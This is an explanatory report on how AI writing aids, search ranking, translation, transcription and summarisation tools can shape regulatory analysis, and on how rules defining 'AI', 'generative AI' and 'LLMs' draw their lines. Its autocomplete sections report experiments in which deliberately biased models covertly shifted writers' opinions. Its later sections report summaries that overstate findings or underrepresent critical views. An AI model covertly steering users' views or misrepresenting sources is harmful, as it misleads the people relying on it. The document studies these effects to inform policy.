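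In 2023 Google also added an AI "Proofread" pane alongside the existing grammar suggestions in Google Docs, although customers needed a separate add-on to use it fully, as Android Central's *Google Docs uses Duet AI as a built-in Grammarly* reported. Users can now hide the bar that offers help from Gemini, but Collab365's trade report *Google adds menu options to hide Gemini suggestions in Docs* notes that the drafting and summarising tools stay active unless someone changes other settings. An analyst could easily hide the bar and think she has turned off the AI.

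Microsoft, by contrast, announced in *Text predictions now off by default in Word and Outlook* that users would have to turn on text predictions, which offer words or phrases. Microsoft's *Text Prediction turned off by default in Outlook* says that in the new Outlook for Windows and Outlook on the web, the change also applies to people who were already using the feature, and only individual users can turn it back on. The change is less clear for Word, where Office Watch's *Text Predictions Now Off by Default in Word and Outlook* points out that the announcement could apply to all installations or only to new ones.

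Microsoft introduced text predictions as part of Editor, its writing checker, and said they would reduce spelling and grammar errors. An exclusion rule that exempts "spelling and grammar tools" might therefore exempt a feature that suggests what to say next. The exemption would be safer if it named the permitted task, such as correcting a word the analyst has already typed.

### Whether suggestions change writers' opinions

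In an early large experiment on this, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused, the software began to show a suggestion of at least two sentences, which she could accept word by word.

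Independent judges then rated each sentence from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). The suggestions moved the average post by 0.29 towards the model's side. Researchers often divide such a difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results vary, to get an effect size called d:

d = 0.29 ÷ 0.58 = 0.5

Laziness explains only part of this effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and the effect was still 0.34 among those who spent four to six minutes on the post.

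Their stated opinions changed less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people who had received positive suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect size was 0.22 for the positive suggestions and 0.19 for the negative ones. Few people noticed the bias. Even among those who disagreed with the model, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

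The researchers hadn't measured anyone's opinion before the task. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed this in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position in the suggestions, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Reading a list of the model's arguments before writing had a weaker effect on a third group, so the influence seems to come partly from meeting the arguments while writing.

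The roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. This result is less certain than the main one, because these people chose to reject the suggestions and may already have differed from the other participants. But if the suggestions did influence them, a rule that covers only accepted text would miss that influence.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote. Folhapress' *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026) reports that the suggestions, now from GPT-4, opposed the death penalty and votes for convicted felons, and supported genetically modified crops and fracking. People who received suggestions moved towards the model's position, while those who wrote without them didn't. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others right after they wrote, but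 neither reduced the shift. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, based on logs of 1,291 writing sessions and interviews in which 19 people watched replays of their own sessions and described what they had been thinking. Writers often read a suggestion before they had worked out their own idea, then decided whether they agreed with the suggestion and developed it. They still felt in control because they could change anything. People who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that writers had accepted directly. Some of this link could run the other way, since the model bases its suggestions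 on what the writer has already typed.

All three studies used models that researchers had deliberately biased, so they show what autocomplete can do but not how much an ordinary product does. The participants were also mostly writing short opinion pieces for pay. An analyst has evidence to consult and colleagues who will question her conclusions, and she may care much more about the result. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of single-word suggestions, similarly notes that paid participants may have less reason to check that a suggestion expresses what they mean. It also cites earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence, so the three studies' results may exaggerate the effect of a feature that offers two or three words. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only over a short period.

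But an analyst might see such suggestions every day for months, on a subject where she hasn't formed a view. Ordinary models also have biases of their own. For example, Trabelsi and colleagues found that they overestimate AI salaries. This is enough reason for a rule meant to protect independence to turn off phrase suggestions while staff write the analysis, although it doesn't let us estimate how far the suggestions would move a cost estimate or a choice of deadline. A warning label would be a poor substitute, since warnings failed for both autocomplete and AI-written paragraphs.

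Mor Naaman, who worked on all three studies, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after he has written down his own thoughts. An agency could likewise allow AI editing only once the analysis is complete. That would protect the analyst's first judgement, but an LLM could still change her "might" to "will" while editing.

### What each tool can change

The main difference between these tools is whether they can change the form of an analysis, its wording or its judgement. In the incident-reporting rule, that might look like this:

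| Tool | What it can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker that lists corrections | Form | "Developr" becomes "developer" |
| Automatic spelling correction | Form, and occasionally meaning by accident | "Noq" becomes "now" when she meant "not" |
| Word completion | Form, if she already has the word in mind | "Regu" becomes "regulation" |
| Grammar corrector | Form and wording | "The developer report" becomes "the developer must report" |
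| Phrase prediction | Wording and judgement | "The cost would be" gains the word "minimal" |
| LLM rewriting a passage | Wording, and judgement if it changes a claim or its certainty | "Might exceed the costs" becomes "will exceed the costs" |
| LLM drafting a paragraph | Wording and judgement | The model supplies the reasons for a three-day deadline |

An exclusion rule can safely permit spelling correction and word completion, whichever of the four purposes it serves, as long as the software keeps the text on the agency's computers and the analyst checks automatic changes. The rule should bar phrase prediction and paragraph drafting if its purpose is independence or accountable reasoning.

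Grammar correction and LLM rewriting are harder to classify, because an analyst may use the same button for both. Many rule drafters will want to permit standard editing, which means correcting spelling, grammar or form without changing the meaning. If a grammar corrector shows each change separately, the analyst can check that the meaning has stayed the same. If an LLM returns a whole new page, she has to compare it with the original line by line. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left most of the AI paragraphs untouched, which suggests that she may not bother.

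## Search ranking, translation, transcription and summarisation

Comparing an edited page with the original is tedious, but the analyst knows what she meant to say. She doesn't have that advantage with the tools that bring her evidence, because she may never learn about a study that a search engine puts on page four or an objection that a summary leaves out.

Search ranking, machine translation, transcription and summarisation can therefore change an analysis without adding any text to it. A drafter needs to know what mistakes these tools make, and whether an analyst could catch them with reasonable effort by checking the output against the source.

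### Search ranking

The oldest kind of search engine matches keywords. It keeps an index, like the one at the back of a book, of the documents that contain each word. To rank them, it counts how often each document uses the search terms and gives more weight to rare terms. One simple formula, known as tf-idf, scores each term like this and adds the scores together:

score = times the term appears in the document × log₁₀(all documents ÷ documents with the term)

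Suppose the analyst searches 100,000 documents for "incident report". If 50,000 of them contain "report" and 2,000 contain "incident", each occurrence of "report" adds 0.3 to a document's score and each occurrence of "incident" adds 1.7. A study that calls the same events "near misses" gets no points for that phrase. The analyst can predict this weakness and run a second search.

Many search engines now add a ranking model trained on examples of searches and good results, often drawn from what earlier users clicked. Such a model can also convert the search and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so a search for "incident" can find "near misses". The analyst usually gets better results, but she can't easily work out why one study ranked first and another fortieth. Clicks are also an imperfect guide to quality. People tend to click whatever is near the top, so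 an AI company's white paper could stay above a better study partly because it already ranked higher.

The best-known evidence that the order of search results can change opinions comes from *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015). Epstein and Robertson ran five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, using search results ordered to favour one candidate. They reported that such rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and that the bias could be disguised so that people showed no awareness of it.

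The 20% is easy to misread. It compares the favoured candidate's supporters before and after the search:

shift = (supporters after − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

If 50 of 100 undecided voters leaned towards a candidate before searching and 60 did afterwards, the shift is 20%, although the candidate gained only ten people. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, criticises how people have quoted these results. Epstein, for instance, has said in articles and interviews that rankings can shift up to 80% of voters in some groups.

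*A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2016), a later paper by the same researchers, reports a replication with a British election and ways to suppress the effect. A replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence. Another limit, shared with the autocomplete studies, is that the researchers created the bias on purpose. An analyst who reads 60 studies for a cost estimate is less exposed to ranking bias than a voter who skims a few pages about an unfamiliar candidate. But she still has to stop at some point, and the ranking determines which studies she reads before then.

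Some search engines now put a written answer above the results. The engine first finds pages that seem relevant, then an LLM writes a reply from passages in them, usually with links. This combines ranking with summarisation, so the answer can contain errors from either step. Suppose the analyst asks which countries make AI developers report serious incidents, and the answer names four. She can check those four by following the links, but if the answer left out a fifth country, she has no link to it and little reason to keep searching, because the list looks complete.

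Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, cite a test of news summaries in which GPT models misrepresented the news in 15% of cases, Perplexity (a search engine that writes answers) in 17%, Copilot in 27% and Gemini in 34%. The figures date from early 2025 at the latest, and the companies have replaced their models several times since, so the figures are a poor estimate of today's rates. They also cover only what the answers included, not the sources that the engine never retrieved.

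### Machine translation

A neural translator splits a sentence into words and parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. It then writes the translation one piece at a time. At each step it estimates which piece is most likely to come next, given the original sentence and the translation so far. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps:

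P(translation | original) = P(1st piece | original) × P(2nd piece | original, 1st piece) × …

Developers train a translation system on many sentences paired with human translations, including text from laws and parliamentary records. The system learns which wordings in the two languages usually correspond, but it has no separate step to check that a legal duty in the original is still a duty in the translation.

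A literal translation can hide a legal duty. The English version of Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act says that providers of high-risk AI systems "shall report" serious incidents. The French version uses the plain present tense, "signalent", because French legal drafters normally express duties that way. Translated literally, it would read "providers report any serious incident", which sounds like a description of what companies already do. An analyst comparing legal duties with voluntary schemes could then wrongly classify the EU's rule as voluntary.

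A good translator would probably get this sentence right, since EU laws are common training material and officials have published both versions. The risk is greater with a regulator's informal guidance or a less widely translated language. Korean writers often leave out the subject of a sentence. If one writes only that someone must report within a day, the translator may have to supply the subject. It could insert the company that built the model or the company that uses it, and the English would be fluent either way.

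Older neural translators usually worked on one sentence at a time, so they might call the same company an "operator" in one paragraph and a "provider" in the next. Newer translation products built on LLMs can use the context of a whole document and follow instructions, such as keeping to an agency's list of legal terms. A user can also ask for other readings of an ambiguous phrase. But an LLM can shorten, smooth or explain a passage when the user only wanted a translation. Mistakes are also harder to notice in its fluent prose than in the broken English of older systems.

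Average quality scores don't help much with this problem. A translation that gets 19 words out of 20 right looks 95% correct, even if the missing word is "not" or "shall". An agency could get a more useful number by translating a few hundred sentences containing duties, taken from laws with official versions in both languages, and counting how many duties changed. The result would probably be too favourable, because the model may have seen those laws in training.

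An analyst who can't read Korean can easily miss a translation error even if she has the English translated back into Korean. If "must" became "should" in the English, the new Korean version will contain the Korean for "should", but she would have to compare the two Korean versions to see the difference. She needs a colleague who knows Korean to check the sentences that matter.

### Transcription

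Speech recognition software first converts a recording into a pattern showing how strong each pitch is from moment to moment. In many current systems, one part of a neural network analyses this pattern and another writes the text a piece at a time, much as translation software does. The second part has learned which words tend to follow each other, so it can work out an unclear word from its context, but it can also write a plausible sentence when nobody has spoken.

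Researchers usually measure accuracy with the word error rate, which compares the transcript with what people really said:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

Word error rate treats every word alike. Suppose a hearing has 15,000 words and the software invents a 12-word sentence in which a witness supports the rule. The error rate rises by only 0.08 percentage points. The formula also divides by the number of words spoken, so it doesn't work for a silent recording.

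Most of the research on invented passages concerns Whisper, an OpenAI model trained on 680,000 hours of audio. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that appeared nowhere in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority.

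If the same rate applied to a two-hour hearing in ten-second clips, about seven of the 720 clips would contain invented text. The true figure could well be lower, because hearing rooms normally have good microphones and Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in recordings with long pauses, which are common in the speech of people with aphasia. But hearings also have pauses, while a witness looks for a document or the panel waits for the next speaker.

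Later studies have looked at recordings without any speech, where everything the software writes is an invention. The rates are much higher:

| Software | Recordings | Share for which it wrote text |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, first test | Non-speech sounds | 40.3% |
| Whisper large-v3, second test | Non-speech sounds | 86.88% |
| Whisper large-v3 after a repair | The same sounds as in the second test | 27.33% |
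| Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR | Noise | 25.2% each |
| Funasr-ASR | Noise | 29.3% |

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) attributes the first figure to Barański and colleagues. Whisper often wrote fillers, applause markers or phrases that sounded like subtitles. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) also describes "looping", in which the software repeats text it has already written. Both faults are fairly easy to spot in a hearing transcript, unlike an extra sentence that fits the discussion.

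The second and third figures come from Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. They found signs inside the model that it was about to invent text, and adjusted its internal values to prevent this, with only a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The difference between 40% and 87% for the same version of Whisper suggests the rate depends heavily on the choice of sounds. The other systems' figures are from *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which compares those systems with its developers' own model on files the developers selected. That model wrote text for 4.5% of the files.

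An agency can't use these percentages to estimate what share of a hearing transcript will be wrong, because a hearing consists mostly of speech. They do show that the problem persisted in newer software. Switching products may not avoid it either, since developers have trained other speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts. But *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites evidence that one of these, Distil-Whisper, invents less text than Whisper on long recordings. It also argues that reviewers can usually recognise inventions that occur within speech.

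### Summaries of single documents

An extractive summariser copies selected sentences from the source. It might score each sentence by how many of the document's main terms it contains and keep the five highest. Its main fault is omission. It can copy "The rule reduced incidents by 30%" and leave out the next sentence, "The study covered only four companies." But every sentence it shows is in the source, so the analyst can find it with a text search.

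An abstractive summariser, such as an LLM, writes new sentences, so it can combine points from different pages, but it can also change those points.

Peters and Chin-Yee studied one such change, in which a summary makes a broader claim than the source. They compared 4,900 summaries from ten LLMs with the scientific abstracts and articles that the models had summarised. They counted a claim as broader if the summary did any of the following:

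- dropped a limit on who the result applied to
- changed a result from the past tense to the present
- turned a finding into a recommendation

In one case, according to the source, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were also taking certain other diabetes drugs. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 model described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

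Four of the newer models summarised the same 100 medical abstracts with different instructions. The table shows how many summaries contained a broad claim when the abstract had none:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also said not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

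Twenty of the abstracts already made a broad claim, so the highest possible score was 80. Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every model in the table except Claude. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is, worked better. Setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad claim by 76% compared with 0.7, but people using an ordinary chatbot often can't change it.

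People exaggerate research too, so the study also compared LLMs with experts who write summaries for doctors. The experts' summaries of 100 medical articles did not make significantly broader claims than the articles themselves. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the LLMs' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'. But the experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might exaggerate more.

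The measure is so strict that changing "coffee did not cause" to "coffee does not cause" counts as a broader claim, although many readers would hardly notice the difference. The models are also at least a year and a half old. Still, the error matters in regulatory analysis because benefits often depend on how far a finding applies. Suppose a study found that 40 hospitals fixed software faults sooner after they began reporting them within three days. If the summary says that fast reporting leads to faster repairs, the analyst may apply the result to AI developers without noticing that nobody has studied them.

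### Summaries of public comments

Thousands of comments are harder to summarise than one study because the summary also has to show which views exist and how common they are. Raso's test with 29 comments suggested that an LLM could capture the major points. Researchers have since tested larger sets and found that a model can correctly identify who supports a rule but give a questionable account of their reasons.

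Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four LLMs 1,260 comments on a federal rule about the food that shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly told support from opposition in 91% to 96% of a human-labelled sample. Each model also had to name the main argument of every comment in one or two words. After the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings, all four models gave the same argument for only 1.4% of the comments, and for 78.3% they gave three or four different ones.

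A convenience store worker, for example, wrote that fixed stock requirements would make perishable food spoil. One model labelled this comment "inventory waste", another labelled it "small store burden", and the other two put it under the impact on small businesses. None of these labels is wrong, but an official who reads only the list of themes might look for a way to reduce waste if the list came from the first model, and consider exempting small shops if it came from another.

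Agreement rose to 29.9% when the researchers gave the models a list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had developed. Even then, the models chose the same category as a person for only 41% to 70% of the sample. The results show that the choice of model partly determines what the public appears to have said. However, the study covered only one rule and compared the models with only one person, whose reading isn't the only reasonable one, so it doesn't show whether people would have agreed with each other more often than the models did.

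In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (2026), Kim, Janssen and colleagues tested whether an LLM's summary of a public comment depends on who wrote it. They took 182 comments on two environmental rules and replaced details about the writers with different names and jobs. Eight LLMs summarised each version. When the writer was presented as a street vendor instead of a financial analyst, the summaries followed the same comment slightly less closely and used simpler language. The writer's gender made no difference, and the results for race were inconsistent.

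The effect of the job was small. Similarity to the original fell by about 1%, and the reading level fell by 0.7 of a school grade. The researchers measured similarity by turning the comment and the summary into lists of numbers and calculating the angle between them:

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A and B are the two lists, and a result of 1 means that they point in the same direction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether they agree on the facts. A summary that changed "three days" to "thirty days" might score almost as well as a correct one. A fall of 1% could therefore mean a few lost details or one important mistake.

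In October 2025, Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, consulted the public on a new national AI strategy. ISED's *Summary of Inputs* (2026) reports that more than 11,300 people gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. The ministry used survey software and LLMs from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to read the responses and find common themes. So companies with a direct interest in AI policy had built the tools that sorted the public's views on it. The ministry also used the output in the report itself, with parts "paraphrased or taken directly", according to the technology news site BetaKit in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*.

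Staff reviewed the process at several stages and wanted it to categorise at least 90% of responses correctly. BetaKit pointed out in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* that ISED hadn't explained how it measured accuracy or what instructions it gave the models. If the process only just met the target, it could have miscategorised about 6,500 responses. The public couldn't easily check the result either, because the government had posted the AI summary and the 32 reports from its expert committee, but not the survey responses (Geist, 2026).

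An outside researcher later tested how well the official summaries of two topics covered 5,253 responses. The first version of the study, Mahajan's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (2026), reported that the summaries did 8% to 9% worse than a random selection of participants. But what appears to be a revised abstract, on The Living Library, reports that the summaries on average covered the responses better than random text of the same length, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the method used to compare meanings.

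Both versions found that the summaries covered critical views least well. In the revised abstract, these were mainly criticism of technology in education and distrust of technology and its oversight. This doesn't prove that the models were biased towards their makers' industry, because officials also shaped the report and any short summary omits something. But sentences selected from the responses gave better coverage at the same length, so length doesn't explain the whole gap. The comparison probably favours the selected sentences somewhat, since a sentence from one response is likely to resemble other responses in style as well as content.

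*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations* found a similar weakness in a larger experiment, which tested 18 LLMs on opinions from 3,000 people about ten questions. The summaries gave too little space to minority positions. The researchers scored them with another model, which they had trained on the judgements of 4,500 people, so the scores' accuracy depends on how well that model imitates human readers. Underrepresenting minority positions matters to an agency because one unusual comment may contain the objection that persuades a court to strike down the rule.

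### What the analyst can check

Whether checking is practical depends on the job as much as the tool. The times below are rough estimates for the incident-reporting rule:

| Job | What she would check against | Time | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a document she can name | The document | Seconds | Very little |
| Search for all the evidence on a question | Another search, with different terms or a different database | Hours | Studies that neither search found |
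| Translation of a report | The original, with a colleague who reads the language | An hour or two for the key passages | Errors in the other passages |
| Transcript of a two-hour hearing | The recording | Minutes for a quotation, at least two hours for everything | Speech missing from the transcript, if she checks only quotations |
| Summary of one study | The study | An hour or two | Very little, if she reads all of it |
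| Summary of 20,000 comments | The comments | About 42 weeks | With a sample, the one comment that matters |

Transcription is the easiest to check because the recording and the text follow the same order. If the agency keeps the recording, the analyst can listen to every passage she plans to quote and to the long pauses, where the software is most likely to invent text. Translation is nearly as easy to check if someone at the agency knows the language, and close to impossible otherwise. The analyst can ask that person to carefully compare the sentences about duties, exceptions, deadlines and amounts with the original.

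She can't compare a search with a complete list of relevant studies, because she doesn't have one. She can estimate how many she has missed by running two searches that work differently. Suppose a keyword search finds 40 relevant studies, a ranking model finds 30, and 24 appear in both:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the searches found 46 different studies, so about four are missing. The estimate assumes that finding a study in one search doesn't make it more likely to appear in the other. Both searches will probably favour well-known work, so the true number missing is likely to be higher. She can also check the references in the studies she has, which doesn't depend on either ranking.

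An analyst can easily check a summary of one study by reading the study, but then she hardly needs the summary. She might sensibly use summaries to decide which studies to read, as long as she relies only on those she has read herself. The software would still have some influence, since a dull or mistaken summary could lead her to skip an important study.

Fully checking mass comments would take more staff time than most agencies could spare. At five minutes each, 20,000 comments would take one person 1,667 hours. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. They used one LLM to remove identifying details from comments and another to check the result, and planned to review 10% to 15% by hand. The software made so many mistakes that they had to review every comment.

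Comparing several models could reduce the work by letting people concentrate on the comments that the models interpret differently, which is roughly what Najera and colleagues recommend. In their study, the four models disagreed on 70% of the comments, even with the experts' list of categories. Reviewing only the cases with three or more themes, or with a disagreement about support and opposition, would have reduced the share people had to read to 21%. But four models can agree and all be wrong, especially if they were trained on similar material.

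A random sample is useful for finding common errors. If the software misreads a share p of the comments and the analyst checks n of them, her chance of seeing at least one mistake is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, a sample of 300 gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. It's much less useful for finding a rare argument. If only one of the 20,000 comments points out that the three-day deadline conflicts with another law, and the summary leaves it out, her sample has a 1.5% chance of including that comment.

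## Defining AI assistance by type of model

An agency could ban these tools based on the technology inside them instead of judging each one separately. Drafters usually define the banned technology as any AI system, any generative AI, or any LLM. Each category contains the next, so narrowing the definition should only remove tools from the ban, not add any.

Existing rules cover AI in general, generative AI, or LLMs, though none was written for regulatory analysis. The broad definition used here comes from European product law, and the generative one comes from an Australian court. A literary prize and a scientific conference have tried to bar LLMs.

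### Any AI system

The European Union's AI Act defines an "AI system" in Article 3(1). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition into seven elements, which appear here in their original order:

| Wording of Article 3(1) | How the Commission reads it |
|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | It runs on hardware and software |
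| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | It can produce an output that no person has specified exactly |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It may keep learning while people use it, but it doesn't have to |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Its developers gave it a goal, or the goal follows from its training data or behaviour |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Its developers built it with machine learning, or with encoded knowledge that it reasons from |
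| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Its output belongs to one of these broad categories |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Its output affects objects, data or other software |

Most of these would fit almost any program, so it is mainly the test of inference that separates AI from other software. A spell-checker with a fixed word list doesn't infer, because it only carries out instructions that a programmer wrote. The developers of a spam filter supply emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and the software infers from them how to tell the two apart. The Act's recital 12, part of its explanatory introduction, leaves out programs that only execute rules written by people.

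The Commission applies this test mainly to how developers built the system. Whether a tool seems clever or does something very dull doesn't settle whether it meets the definition. The guidelines list spam filters, speech recognition and models that predict the next piece of text as examples of AI.

Some software that never learned from data also counts as AI. Older language programs that analyse sentences using encoded grammar qualify because they reason from expert knowledge. A grammar checker with hand-written rules might therefore be an AI system, although recital 12 seems to exclude it. When a program adds an "s" to a verb, it is hard to tell whether it is reasoning from rules or merely executing them.

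The guidelines leave out four groups of systems:

- Systems that improve or speed up established mathematical methods, such as linear and logistic regression. One example uses machine learning to approximate cloud physics in a weather forecast.
- Basic data processing, such as filtering a database by date, ordinary spreadsheets, charts and statistical tests on survey results.
- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb that programmers wrote. A chess program that scores positions without having learned from past games belongs here.
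- Simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

These exclusions would let the analyst on the incident-reporting rule keep using her spreadsheet, sort comments by date and test whether a difference is statistically significant. She could probably use a keyword search too, because people wrote its scoring formula. A search engine that learned its ranking from users' clicks would count as AI.

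The exclusions are less clear for software that sorts comments. The Commission says that many years of settled use can indicate that a system does only basic processing, but it calls spam filters AI even though they are decades old. An engineer can also build a spam filter with logistic regression, a method that the first exclusion mentions. Someone who built a comment sorter the same way could find support in the guidelines for calling it AI or for excluding it.

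The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission published a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025). In the formal text, which followed in July, the Commission tells readers not to apply the definition mechanically and says that no complete list of AI systems is possible.

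American definitions can reach even simpler software. Suppose the economist knows what an older reporting law cost 50 companies, and wants to estimate the cost of the new rule for a company of any size. She might fit a straight line:

estimated cost = a + b × number of employees

The software chooses a and b to make the total squared error as small as possible:

total squared error = sum over all 50 companies of (actual cost − estimated cost)²

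In a sense, the program has learned two numbers from data. Developers train a neural network in much the same way, by adjusting its numbers to reduce an error, but it may have billions of them. The EU guidelines would probably leave the economist's regression out. But a lawyer could argue that a 2018 US defence act covers it, because the act counts as AI any artificial system that "can learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets". According to an analysis in *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions, this definition is broad enough to cover nearly any intelligent system.

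The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made that argument easier with its 2025 memo on agencies' use of AI. The memo says that "no system should be considered too simple" to qualify as AI, according to the law firm Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025). An agency that used this wording in a ban might prohibit economists' most basic method.

A broad definition of AI does little harm when a second step narrows what the law regulates. The AI Act bans a few practices and attaches its main duties to high-risk systems and to certain systems that must be transparent. The European Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. Cavello and colleagues find that other laws also often rely on terms such as "high-risk system" or "consequential decision" to determine what they cover. An exclusion rule that copies the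 definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act and bars everything it covers has no second step, so it would stop the analyst from using a search engine.

### Any generative AI

A ban on generative AI would still allow regressions, spam filters and ranked search results, since none of them creates new content. The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, has had rules aimed specifically at generative AI since February 2025. Witnesses may not use generative AI to produce the content of their affidavits, and experts need the court's permission before using it to draft a report.

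The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025) defines the technology as AI that can create new content, including text, images or sounds, from patterns in its training material. Read literally, the definition covers machine translation, because an English version of a Korean report is new text, and it might cover transcription. The court therefore exempts technology that merely corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes, translates or helps with formatting, as long as it "otherwise does not generate substantive content".

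An earlier version of this list, which survives in the District Court of New South Wales' *District Court General Practice Note 2*, exempted spelling, grammar, transcription and formatting but didn't mention translation. The Supreme Court added translation in January 2025, a few days before the rules took effect, and described the change to that paragraph as a minor clarification. But the change could have decided whether the restrictions applied to anyone translating documents for a case. The state's Local Court has since adopted the Supreme Court's rules, including any future amendments, in the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

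The definition describes a technology, but the exemptions depend on the task, so an LLM could be exempt when it only translates but not when it drafts an affidavit. The court wants affidavits to contain the witness's own knowledge, and a translation can serve that purpose. The exemption suits regulatory analysis less well if the purpose is independence, because a translation model can mistranslate a foreign company's legal duty as a suggestion.

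Search engines cause a different difficulty. The court's rules don't apply to an engine that lists websites without producing "an apparently personalised textual answer". Many engines now put such an answer above the list. If the analyst searches for a statute and an unrequested AI answer appears, the engine no longer fits the exemption, even if she ignores the answer. The court separately exempts dedicated legal research software that uses AI to search legislation, judgments and legal books. An agency would need a similar exemption for its databases of studies.

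### Any LLM: the Nebula Awards

A rule that bars only LLMs is still imprecise, because an LLM has no exact size or recipe. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) quotes the official US definition from an executive order, which describes an LLM as "a generative AI model trained on vast, diverse datasets" that can produce natural-language responses. The definition gives no number for "vast". It's also unclear how diverse the data must be, since a translation model trained only on pairs of matching sentences may have a vast dataset that isn't very diverse.

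The Nebula Awards show how hard it is to write a ban around this term. Members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) nominate and vote for the winners of these awards, which are among the main prizes for science fiction and fantasy. On 19 December 2025, SFWA announced its first detailed rules on LLMs in *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025). Works "wholly written" with generative LLM tools were ineligible. Authors who had used an LLM at any point in the writing process had to disclose it, and voters would see on the ballot how the LLM had been used.

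The word "wholly" left a large loophole. Sanford pointed out the same day, in *SFWA changes Nebula Award rules to allow partial LLM usage*, that an author could have an LLM write an entire story, change a few words and enter it. But much of the anger was about partly AI-written work, which the association had meant to allow. According to Gizmodo's *Nebula Awards Yelled at Until They Completely Ban Use of AI*, the controversy came from the disclosure rule, which let such work onto the ballot.

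The board replaced both rules within hours. In *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards*, Ristau (2025), the association's president, announced that works written "either wholly or partially" by LLM tools were now ineligible. Authors still had to disclose any use of these tools during the writing process, and disclosed use now disqualified the work.

This closed the loophole but made the rule too broad. One of Sanford's readers asked whether the association would disqualify authors for using Google, since an LLM now supplies answers with the search results. The new wording didn't clearly settle this. Looking up how a sailing ship works is arguably part of writing a novel about one, and "at any point" has no exception for an answer the author never asked for.

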